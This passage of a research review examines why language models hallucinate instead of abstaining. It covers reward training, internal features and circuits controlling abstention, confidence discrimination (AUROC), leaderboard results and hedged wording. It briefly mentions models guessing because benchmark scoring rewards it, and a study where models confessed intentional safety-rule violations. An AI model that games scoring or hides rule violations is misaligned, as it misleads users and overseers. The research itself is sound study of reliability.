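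They ran four versions of the training three times each, and the differences between versions weren't consistent. They also tested two ways of filtering the original model's answers without retraining it. One used the model's own estimate of how likely an answer was to be right, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. The other used a separately trained selector. The table shows scores averaged over the two thresholds, where always abstaining scores 0.

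| Method | Answered on TriviaQA | Error share on TriviaQA | Score on TriviaQA | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model with a confidence filter | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Original model with a trained selector | 31% | 15% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

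Reinforcement learning roughly halved the error share, but in doing so it cut right answers from about 45 per 100 questions with the original model to about 21 with the best trained version. The selector gave about 26 right answers, with fewer errors. It also took much less time to train, at under 2 hours for three runs compared with almost 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement-learning runs. The automatic marking rejected some valid answers, so all the error shares are probably too high, but the selector still did better after a person corrected part of the marking.

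Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about TruthRL by comparing it with a filter that withheld exactly as many answers. On average, 27% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31% for the filter. But the original model would have been wrong on about 84% or 85% of the questions each withheld, so the two were equally good at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL had the lower error rate because training had also improved its answers.

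Training models only for accuracy and then filtering the results brought the error share down to 26%. So abstention training can reduce errors without making a model better at deciding when to abstain. With a simple filter, 24% of answers were wrong, compared with 29% for R-Tuning.

### New subjects and long answers

Some of the gains carry over to new questions. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but TruthRL also reduced errors on the other three sets. On grade-school mathematics, Llama's errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly.

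A model that abstains more can still be unreliable when it does answer. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Llama's errors fell from 65% to 16% of questions after TruthRL training. But it answered so few questions correctly that about two-thirds of the answers it gave were still wrong.

R-Tuning carried over to mathematics much worse. Llama solved 83% of the problems before the training but abstained on 91.3% of them afterwards. It had learned to abstain from factual questions, and it then also abstained from mathematics problems it could solve.

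Terven and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They trained and adjusted all their methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, every method scored worse than always abstaining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on examples of abstention generalizes poorly across subjects, and that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to abstain.

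All these results concern short answers, so they are weak evidence about reports and essays, where Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much less. A long answer is hard to reward because it can be partly right. If it contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the answer has a 36% chance of containing no errors. A rule that scores the whole answer and requires 50% confidence would teach the model to abstain, although 19 of the 20 claims are probably true. Teaching the model to leave out or hedge the doubtful claim would be more useful, but that requires scoring each claim separately.

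### What developers disclose about their methods

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it doesn't imply any particular threshold for how confident a model should be before answering.

OpenAI says in its article on hallucinations that its latest models hallucinate less often, but the article doesn't explain how the company achieved this. The *Nature* paper doesn't explain it either, though three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI.

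OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it penalized errors in training, how large any penalty was, whether it used examples of knowledge gaps, or how many right answers it gave up. Any of the methods above could produce a model that abstains more, and outside tests can't show which one was used because they record only the model's answers. This is also true of AA-Omniscience's results for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. The experiments on small models show what changing the rewards can do, but they don't show which methods the leading companies used.

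### Do users and buyers want a model that abstains?

A company that sells a more cautious model may lose customers to a competitor whose model always answers. With the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions, and a user who checks every answer anyway might prefer to have them. Kalai and colleagues also accept that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests that state one are less realistic.

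Their best reply is that a cautious model can still guess when asked. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess on SimpleQA, the cautious GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, 21.8% right to 20.2%. A buyer could therefore have a model that is cautious by default but guesses on request. But this works fully only if models respond well to instructions about risk, and the leading models still answered too often when the penalty for an error was 3 points.

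### Why confident errors continue despite tests that punish them

The AA-Omniscience test has deducted a point for each wrong answer since November 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol came out later, yet it still guessed almost every time it lacked the answer. If models guess because of how tests are scored, this penalty should have discouraged GPT-5.6 Sol from guessing.

Kalai and colleagues reply that one good hallucination test has little effect against hundreds that reward guessing, so the main tests have to change. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this argument. It made far fewer errors than Sol on AA-Omniscience, but its overall score on the Intelligence Index was no higher. Changes in other abilities may have offset the improvement, but a customer comparing only the overall scores would not have seen the drop in errors.

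The TruthRL experiment shows that rewarding only accuracy produces more guessing. But the evidence in this section doesn't prove that leaderboards cause companies to train models that guess, because companies mostly don't disclose how they choose their rewards. Better rewards also can't remove every confident error, because a model that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 95% will answer even when the threshold for answering is 90%.

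## What happens inside a model that answers when it should abstain?

When a model invents a fact about someone, it has often recognized the name without having the fact. In the models whose internals researchers have examined, a familiar name weakens a tendency to say "I can't answer", and the model then gives a plausible guess. Some other wrong answers involve internal activity much like that behind right ones, so there may be nothing to make the model abstain.

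### How the layers add up to a next word

To choose the next token, a model turns the prompt into lists of numbers and updates them layer by layer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and uses lists of 2,560 numbers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Each component adds its output to the running list, so earlier contributions remain part of the sum.

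After the last layer, the model compares the finished list with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives the token a higher score and makes the model more likely to choose it. Because the finished list is a sum, the score is too, so researchers can calculate how much each component raised or lowered it. The calculation is approximate, since the model rescales the list before the comparison and researchers treat that scale as fixed.

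Suppose a user asks who discovered a certain comet. The model's two most likely first words are "The", which would begin an answer, and "Unfortunately", which would begin an abstention. An early attention head raises the score of "The" relative to "Unfortunately" by 4 points, a middle MLP raises it by 3, and a late head lowers it by 5. "The" finishes 2 points ahead, so the model answers. If the late head had lowered the score by 8, the model would have abstained.

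### A familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced contributions like these in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognizable, such as sports or people's names. They asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't know the name, and it replied that it could find no record of him.

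A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Any question from a user activates them, so Haiku abstains by default. An unfamiliar name makes them more active. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave a word that suggested doubt, such as "Hypothetical".

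The default comes from post-training. When the researchers gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with pickleball.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar switch in three smaller open models, two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One feature responded to known names of all four kinds, and another responded to unknown names, including "Michael Joordan" and a movie called "20 Angry Men".

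Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing the feature's influence sharply reduced abstentions. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly, but made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained version of Gemma, and the same features controlled abstention in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected abstention to a recognition signal that the model already had. The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads use a name to retrieve facts, and they attended less to the name when the unknown-name feature was strong.

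The same kind of control exists in a model that reasons before answering. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) gave 64 pairs of questions to Qwen3-4B, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a made-up novel. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the real and made-up versions.

Adding this difference in some of the middle layers made the model abstain more, even on questions about real things, and subtracting it made the model abstain less on questions about made-up things. Random changes had neither effect. The pattern was nearly identical with reasoning on or off.

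### Knowing the name but not the fact

The switch fails when the model has learned a name but not the fact the user wants. Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku abstained.

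Karpathy's name activated several of the same "known" features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the "known" features enough, Haiku abstained on Karpathy too. Without that change, nothing stopped Haiku from guessing, and a famous deep-learning paper was a reasonable guess.

A recognition signal would also explain why Llama 3 70B guessed more about larger companies in Shah and colleagues' study, and why models in Fan and colleagues' study abstained less on real but obscure works than on made-up ones. However, neither study looked inside the models.

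This account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku abstain on Michael Jordan, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get clear effects. Ferrando and colleagues made changes about twice as large as the model's entire normal activity at that point. These experiments show that a feature can control abstention, but they are weaker evidence of how much it does so in ordinary use.

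### Measuring the balance between answering and abstaining

A study from September 2026 measures this balance in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, list 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and the "I" of "I don't know". They treat every other token as the start of an answer. Their commit-abstain margin is

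margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token.

A margin of zero or more means that the model's top answering token scores at least as high as its top abstaining token. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no known answer. The scores are logarithmic, so its top answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as likely as its top abstaining token.

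Nguyen and colleagues calculate the margin before the model writes anything. The margin could be misleading, because a reply might begin with "The" and go on to say that the passage doesn't give the answer. So they also had the models write full replies, and the margin matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured how well the margin separates the two kinds using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The table shows averages over the ten models.

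| Question set | Why some questions have no answer | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows, as with unsolved problems and future events | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage provided doesn't contain the answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed for the answer is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
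| All three | | 0.811 | 27% | 29% |

The margin was better than chance for every model on every set, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. They still answered 27% of the unanswerable ones. The share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

They also abstained on 29% of the questions they could have answered, so overconfidence isn't the only problem. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 2% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions but abstained on 74% of the answerable ones. On that set, a cutoff below zero would have let it answer many more of the answerable questions.

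### Switching components on and off

To find which components determine the margin, Nguyen and colleagues selected between 72 and 87 promising attention heads and MLPs in each model and gave each one an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). A program then adjusted these settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while the model's own parameters stayed fixed.

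Starting from these settings, they ran the program twice more, adding pressure to turn every dial up in one run and down in the other. Components that make little difference follow the pressure. They classed a component as promoting answers if it stayed on despite the pressure to turn it off, and as promoting abstention if it stayed off despite the pressure to turn it on. They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept only the components that got the same label at least eight times.

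The retained components are called the commit-abstain circuit. Across models, the circuit contains a median of 5.2% of the attention heads and MLPs, with a range of 2.0% to 11.8%. In Gemma 3 12B, it has just 16 components. The circuit's contributions alone gave the same decision as the full margin in 88% of cases on average, and most disagreements occurred when the decision was close.

The margin in favor of answering grows over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model goes on to abstain. When the model correctly abstains, the margin then drops sharply below zero. When it wrongly answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then drops too little to reverse the decision. Components that promote answering also tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. In the first 70% of the layers, they outnumber them by 2.5 to 1 on average.

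Nguyen and colleagues also amplified each group. When they tripled the abstention group's output, the models answered 19.7% of the unanswerable test questions, down from 29.6%, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Tripling the answering group's output made the models answer more unanswerable questions and wrongly abstain less often.

When they multiplied the answering group's outputs by 1,000, the models almost stopped abstaining wrongly. Amplifying the abstention group by the same factor still left the models answering about 26% of the unanswerable questions. They conclude that the pushes toward abstention act as corrections and are often too weak to overturn what came before. This is weaker evidence than the build-up through the layers, because a model never runs with any component amplified 1,000 times.

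The labels for the two groups can also be misleading, because the method sorts components by how their contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose a component changes the margin by −0.3 when a question is answerable and by −1.5 when it isn't. It pushes toward abstention in both cases, and more strongly when the model should abstain. But the method would put it in the answering group, because −0.3 is higher than −1.5.

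This may explain why, oddly, removing the answering group changed 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Some of the components that help models abstain are therefore probably labeled as answering components.

### A program that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to read the contributions of the circuit's components and predict whether a question is answerable. If the predicted chance is too low, the model abstains. On test questions, this policy raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, so the improvement didn't come simply from abstaining more.

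A similar network given randomly chosen components from outside the circuit got 69.4% of decisions right, hardly better than the models alone. The circuit therefore contains useful information that the margin loses by adding everything into one number, since two questions can have the same margin for different reasons.

In one case, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It answered yes, with a margin of 7.94. A single MLP contributed 8.27, and without it the margin would have been just below zero. The added policy made the model abstain.

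KUQ classes this question as unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but a cautious yes seems a reasonable reply. Some of the "wrong" answers in the study may therefore be harmless. Most of the policy's gain also comes from KUQ, where it was about 22 points, compared with 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue, so the network may partly have learned what open research questions look like. The average gain was 6.9 points on two question sets that the network hadn't seen in training.

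The policy also worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the test on the leading closed models, because it requires access to a model's internal activity.

A more important limit is that the study covers only unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable ones. The passage or the wording of an unanswerable question often reveals that it has no answer. A question about a date the model misremembers contains no such clue, so the 12.2-point gain doesn't predict how much a model would improve on a test such as AA-Omniscience.

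### When the right answer loses at the last step

Some wrong answers to answerable questions come from a different failure, in which the model contains signs of the right answer but outputs another word. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied this failure in eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions about facts such as birthplaces and authors.

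The researchers applied the model's final scoring step to its middle layers, as though the model had to answer early. They then checked whether the first token of the right answer scored higher there than answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces when the question asked for a birthplace. In a substantial share of the failures, the right token scored higher, but the model still output something else.

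Common words have an advantage at the final step, but removing it rarely brought back the right answer. When Ruscio and Thompson made a stronger change, raising the right token's support to the level typical of the model's successes, that token came first in more than half of the failures in most of the models.

Even then, most of the complete answers were wrong. A model that starts with "San" could continue with "Diego" when the answer is San Francisco. The researchers also had to know the right answer to look for it, and a model in ordinary use isn't given the answer.

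For some facts, a model answered correctly with one question layout or instruction line and incorrectly with another. When researchers copied internal activity from the successful attempt into the failed one, support for the right answer increased. In such cases, abstaining would prevent the error but also give up a correct answer that the model can produce.

### Errors that look like knowledge

A model can also be wrong because it has learned a strong but misleading association. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", where he lived for many years, so a model may say he was born there instead of in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared such errors with right answers and with wrong answers that have no strong association with the name in the question.

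To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for right answers. Llama 3 8B made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 (16%) were associated.

This method selects errors that resemble right answers in one respect, so some similarity is inevitable, but the resemblance went further. Names activated the model about as strongly in associated errors as in right answers, and the internal activity just before the answer overlapped heavily. Other errors formed a separate cluster. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something, and is a much weaker sign of whether what it recalls is true.

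Associated errors were most common for well-known subjects, rising from 1% of all answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views to 14% for those with the most. Other errors fell from 94% to 34% over the same range. Users who ask about well-known subjects therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors are hard to detect from the model's internal states.

Training a model to abstain also works less well on errors that involve a strong association. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse 1,000 questions it had got wrong without such an association, and to keep answering 1,000 it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions of the first kind, but also 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions where its errors did involve a strong association, it refused only 33% of new questions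 of that kind.

A model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters answered correctly in all six attempts. When they added a short introduction before the same questions, some of the answers became wrong. In one version, the user sounded like a child asking for help with a school project.

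They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors scored above the threshold, so a filter that blocks answers below it would have let them through. A higher threshold would have caught more errors but also blocked more right answers.

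Post-training seems to make models more certain of their errors. About 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the chat version. Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as the smaller 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

A second introduction, about two students taking a test, produced many of the same high-certainty errors, so the errors weren't random. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the two sets of errors overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

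The 10% to 40% range applies only to errors on questions that a model can otherwise answer, and Simhi and colleagues chose introductions that they expected to cause mistakes. They also measured certainty from the model's output probabilities, so its internal activations could still contain a sign that the answer is wrong.

They deliberately left out cases where the model has learned a wrong answer as though it were right. If many web pages give the same false date for a treaty, a model may repeat it every time with high certainty. The model may then show no internal sign of the error, because it learned the false date the same way it learns true ones.

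## Can a model tell its errors from its knowledge well enough to abstain only on the errors?

Models can't yet tell their errors from their knowledge well enough to abstain only on the errors. A model's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the confidence levels overlap, so a model that withholds its doubtful answers also withholds some right ones. Google's newest models seem to lose fewer right answers this way than earlier research would predict, though their published scores don't show how many.

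### Why calibration isn't enough

A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60 out of 100 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help it choose which questions to abstain on. An abstention threshold below 60% lets all 40 errors through, and a higher one withholds the 60 right answers along with the errors.

Now suppose the model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% confidence to the other 50, of which 15 are right. It is still perfectly calibrated, but it also has some discrimination. If it abstains on the second group, it avoids 35 of its 40 errors and loses 15 of its 60 right answers.

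AUROC measures this. There are 2,400 ways to pair one of the 60 right answers with one of the 40 wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, and the two tie in 750. Counting a tie as half gives 1,950 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.81. For the model that always gives 60%, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix. If a model's answers at 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, a developer can relabel 90% as 70%. Terven and colleagues did something similar for their confidence filter. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its answers was correct, compared the scores it gave to "True" and "False", and used 500 separate questions to convert the difference into a probability. Such a conversion leaves the answers in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination, which takes new information about individual answers.

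### What it costs to remove errors

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that models without search had become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and much less by better recognizing which facts they lack. They conjectured that models may not have enough information to separate all their errors from their right answers. If so, a developer who wants almost no errors has to make the model abstain on many questions it would have answered correctly. Most developers have chosen to keep those right answers.

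The evidence is a plot of leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the models rarely abstained and made many errors. Those that made fewer errors also gave fewer right answers, and no model combined high accuracy with very few errors.

Most of the AUROC values collected from studies of factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, while the results for GPT-4o-mini on writing biographies were only 0.68 to 0.72.

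One simulation estimated how many right answers would be lost by abstaining when confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. It used 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. The right answers had higher confidence on average, but with a large overlap. Confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, so any right answers lost would be due to its weak ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Raising the confidence threshold for answering until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5% of all questions withheld 52% of the right answers.

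At an AUROC of 0.85, a model would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers to achieve the same reduction in errors. That share falls below 5% only once the AUROC reaches 0.95. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 questions, of which the model would answer 750 correctly and 250 wrongly if it never abstained.

| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Error share of answers |
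|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 390 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 210 | 8% |
| 0.95 | more than 712 | 50 | fewer than 38 | under 7% |

In the first row, the model abstains on 590 questions, and about two-thirds of the answers it withholds would have been right. Even so, 12% of the answers it gives are wrong, because the 5% target is a share of all questions, including those it doesn't answer.

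A user might reasonably want only 5% of the given answers to be wrong. With the simulation's confidence scores, the model could then give only about 20 right answers and one wrong one. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the extreme end of an invented distribution, but this target clearly requires the model to withhold many more right answers than a looser one would.

A real test gave a similar result. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, the change in its results suggested that its usual caution had prevented 73% of its errors but also 27% of its right answers. If the model's confidence in its right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81.

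### More knowledge or better abstention?

Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, fits the argument that models improve mainly by knowing more. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it took first place on AA-Omniscience mainly because its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous leader in accuracy. Its hallucination rate remained high.

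Later models from Google and OpenAI fit less well. The table shows scores on the original edition of the test. The scores for the Gemini 3 models and GPT-5.5 come from earlier Artificial Analysis rankings, and those for the two newest models come from its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The number of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, so it is approximate.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Abstained or partly correct |
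|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 20 | 17 |

Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, wrong answers fell by 80%, the same as in the simulation. Right answers fell by only 11%, compared with 28% in the simulation even at an AUROC of 0.85. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 6 more right answers than GPT-5.5 while giving 17 fewer wrong ones.

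The argument therefore fits Anthropic's recent progress better than Google's or OpenAI's. But a fall in errors doesn't prove that a model has become better at recognizing them. Argon may know more than Gemini 3 Pro did, in which case comparing the two would undercount the right answers Argon withheld. If Argon could have answered 65 questions correctly, it withheld 15 of those answers, or 23%, out of caution.

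### Did Google buy fewer errors with right answers?

The best clue comes from Gemini 4 Carbon. On the revised edition of the test, Argon gave 48 right answers and about 2 wrong ones per 100 questions. At high reasoning effort, Carbon gave 58 right and between 4 and 5 wrong, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%.

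*Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) points out that Google's model card describes Carbon as "based on Gemini 4 Argon". If both models have the same knowledge, Argon withheld about 10 answers per 100 that it could have given correctly. About 80% of Carbon's additional answers were right, so most users would probably want them.

But Google also says Carbon uses more tokens than Argon to explore and reason. The extra reasoning may have helped Carbon recall facts that Argon couldn't, and Carbon may have learned new facts in further training. So the difference of 10 right answers is only suggestive.

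Carbon's hallucination rate at medium effort is 4%, the same as Argon's. Comparing Carbon's right answers at medium and high effort would help, because the model would be the same. If it gave 50 right answers at medium effort, lowering the hallucination rate would have eliminated 8 of the 58 right answers it gave at high effort.

Argon probably did withhold some right answers, but its results are too good for a very weak confidence signal. With the simulation's signal, a model would need to get more than 90 of the 100 questions right when made to answer them all in order to give 48 right answers and only 2 wrong ones when it can abstain. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, gets 79 right. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, a model would need to get about 80 right, again assuming bell curves.

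Argon's discrimination on this test is therefore probably above the range that Yona and colleagues collected. One reason may be that AA-Omniscience's questions cover 42 topics and vary widely in difficulty. A model could do well by abstaining on whole kinds of questions, such as details of minor county court cases, even if it couldn't distinguish a correct answer from an equally obscure wrong one.

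Fable 5.2 gives 31 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon, but also about 10 more wrong ones. Its high accuracy shows how much a developer can gain by giving a model more knowledge, but is only weak evidence of how well the model recognizes the limits of that knowledge.

A developer could combine the two routes by applying a confidence filter to Fable 5.2's answers. A filter with an AUROC of 0.85, set to remove 80% of the errors, would leave about 57 right answers and 2 or 3 wrong ones. That would be more right answers than Argon gives, with about as few errors. The estimate is optimistic because Fable 5.2 already abstains on some doubtful questions, so its remaining errors may be harder to separate from its right answers.

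Google or Artificial Analysis could measure how many right answers Argon loses by abstaining if they ran it twice on the same questions, once with abstention allowed and once with instructions to answer everything. If its right answers rose from 48 to 50 in the second run, abstaining had lost very few, but if they rose to 65, it had lost 26% of the answers Argon could get right.

Showing that newer models are better at telling their errors from their knowledge would also require a confidence score for every answer from both old and new models. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting right answers against errors at every confidence threshold. A newer model is better at this if it gives more right answers than its predecessor at the same error rate. Otherwise, the developer may only have raised the threshold for answering.

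Even this comparison would mix how well a model recognizes its errors with how much it knows, because a model that knows more also gives more right answers at a given error rate. Comparing the share of right answers each model loses for a given cut in errors would remove most of that advantage.

### An unused warning or a weak one

Nguyen and colleagues, who traced the internal balance between answering and abstaining, describe hallucination as a failure of control, in which other activity outweighs the model's internal signal that it can't answer. Yona and colleagues think that for many errors this signal is too weak or absent.

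The balance that Nguyen and colleagues measured separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, which they call a reliable signal. Yona and colleagues consider nearly the same AUROC, 0.79, too low to avoid losing many right answers. Both can be right, because any AUROC above 0.5 shows that a model has some information for telling the cases apart, while abstaining only on errors requires a value close to 1.

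The diagnoses imply different results. If the warning is strong but unused, a program that reads the model's internal activity should prevent many errors and restore right answers that the model had withheld. Training the model to use the warning should also help, including on new subjects. If the warning is weak, neither method can remove many errors without losing right answers, so the developer has to give the model more knowledge.

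Some results support the first prediction. The small network that Nguyen and colleagues attached to their models reduced both wrong decisions to answer and wrong decisions to abstain. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained let through more right answers than the confidence filter did, and a smaller share of the answers it let through were wrong. Both screened the same answers, so the improvement can't have come from better answers.

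But the selector didn't work well on a different set of questions. Terven and colleagues trained it on 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions, and on NQ-Open it still scored below a system that always abstains. It may have learned which trivia questions are hard for the model rather than a general sign of error. Nguyen and colleagues' 12-point improvement also came mostly from one of their three question sets.

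Yona and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to confess their own misconduct learned to admit intentional violations of safety rules, but not hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent internally. This is plausible but not conclusive, since the models might have an internal signal of their errors that a different kind of training could teach them to use.

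The type of error probably explains much of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues studied unanswerable questions, which often contain a clue that is missing when a model misremembers a fact. Wrong answers to ordinary questions also differ in type. Cheang and colleagues could train a model to refuse most of the questions where its errors had no strong association behind them, but only a third of the questions where the errors had one.

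Suppose a model gives 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. For 200 of the errors, its confidence is lower than for any right answer. For the other 50, its confidence is distributed exactly as it is for the right answers. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

This model could abstain on the 200 recognizable errors without losing any right answers. To avoid half of the remaining 50 errors, it would also have to withhold half of its right answers, which is 375. The first diagnosis would be correct for the 200 errors and the second for the 50.

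The example also shows why AUROC alone can't determine how many correct answers are lost to abstention. In the simulation, that loss fell below 5% only from an AUROC of 0.95, but here an AUROC of 0.90 is enough to remove 80% of the errors without losing any correct answers. Argon's results could come from a similar mixture, in which most errors are easy to recognize and a few are nearly impossible to recognize.

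Some researchers think that models represent whether a statement is true, but that current methods aren't good enough to read these representations. Yona and colleagues support the search for them but doubt that they exist for the huge number of obscure facts, partly because existing detectors often fail on new kinds of questions.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If a model can't abstain only on its errors, it could still show which answers are doubtful. Yona and colleagues propose that a model should word each claim to match how consistently it gives that answer. Suppose it answers a question about a treaty ten times, giving 1846 six times and other years four times. Its internal confidence in 1846 is 1 − 4 ÷ 10, or 0.6.

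They compare this with decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim on the basis of the wording alone. "It was signed in 1846" might have a decisiveness close to 1, which is 0.4 too high. "I think it was 1846, but I'm not sure" might be close to 0.6. A reply's score is

1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|,

taken over all its claims. The flat statement therefore scores about 0.6 and the hedged one close to 1.

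Hedging avoids the main drawback of abstention. If a model abstains on a group of answers with 60% confidence, it discards the 60% that are right to avoid the 40% that are wrong. If it hedges instead, the user gets all the answers and can check the ones that matter.

The task is also easier in principle than detecting errors. The model only has to determine how likely it would be to give a different year if asked again, not whether the treaty was really signed in 1846. A developer can measure that likelihood without a reference answer by sampling more replies.

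So far, models do this poorly. Researchers average the scores evenly over all levels of internal confidence, because otherwise a model could score well just by being certain most of the time. A model that states everything as certain would score 0.5, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Yona and colleagues report that several methods have shown promise, including special prompts, training on hedged examples and direct changes to a model's internal activity. Models trained to reason also express their confidence better, though some of them hallucinate more.

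Examples used to train a model to hedge may teach it to doubt facts it has since learned, a problem that also affects training on knowledge gaps. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare. In many tests this would look like self-knowledge, but the model would hedge on obscure facts it knows well and confidently give the wrong birthday for a famous person.

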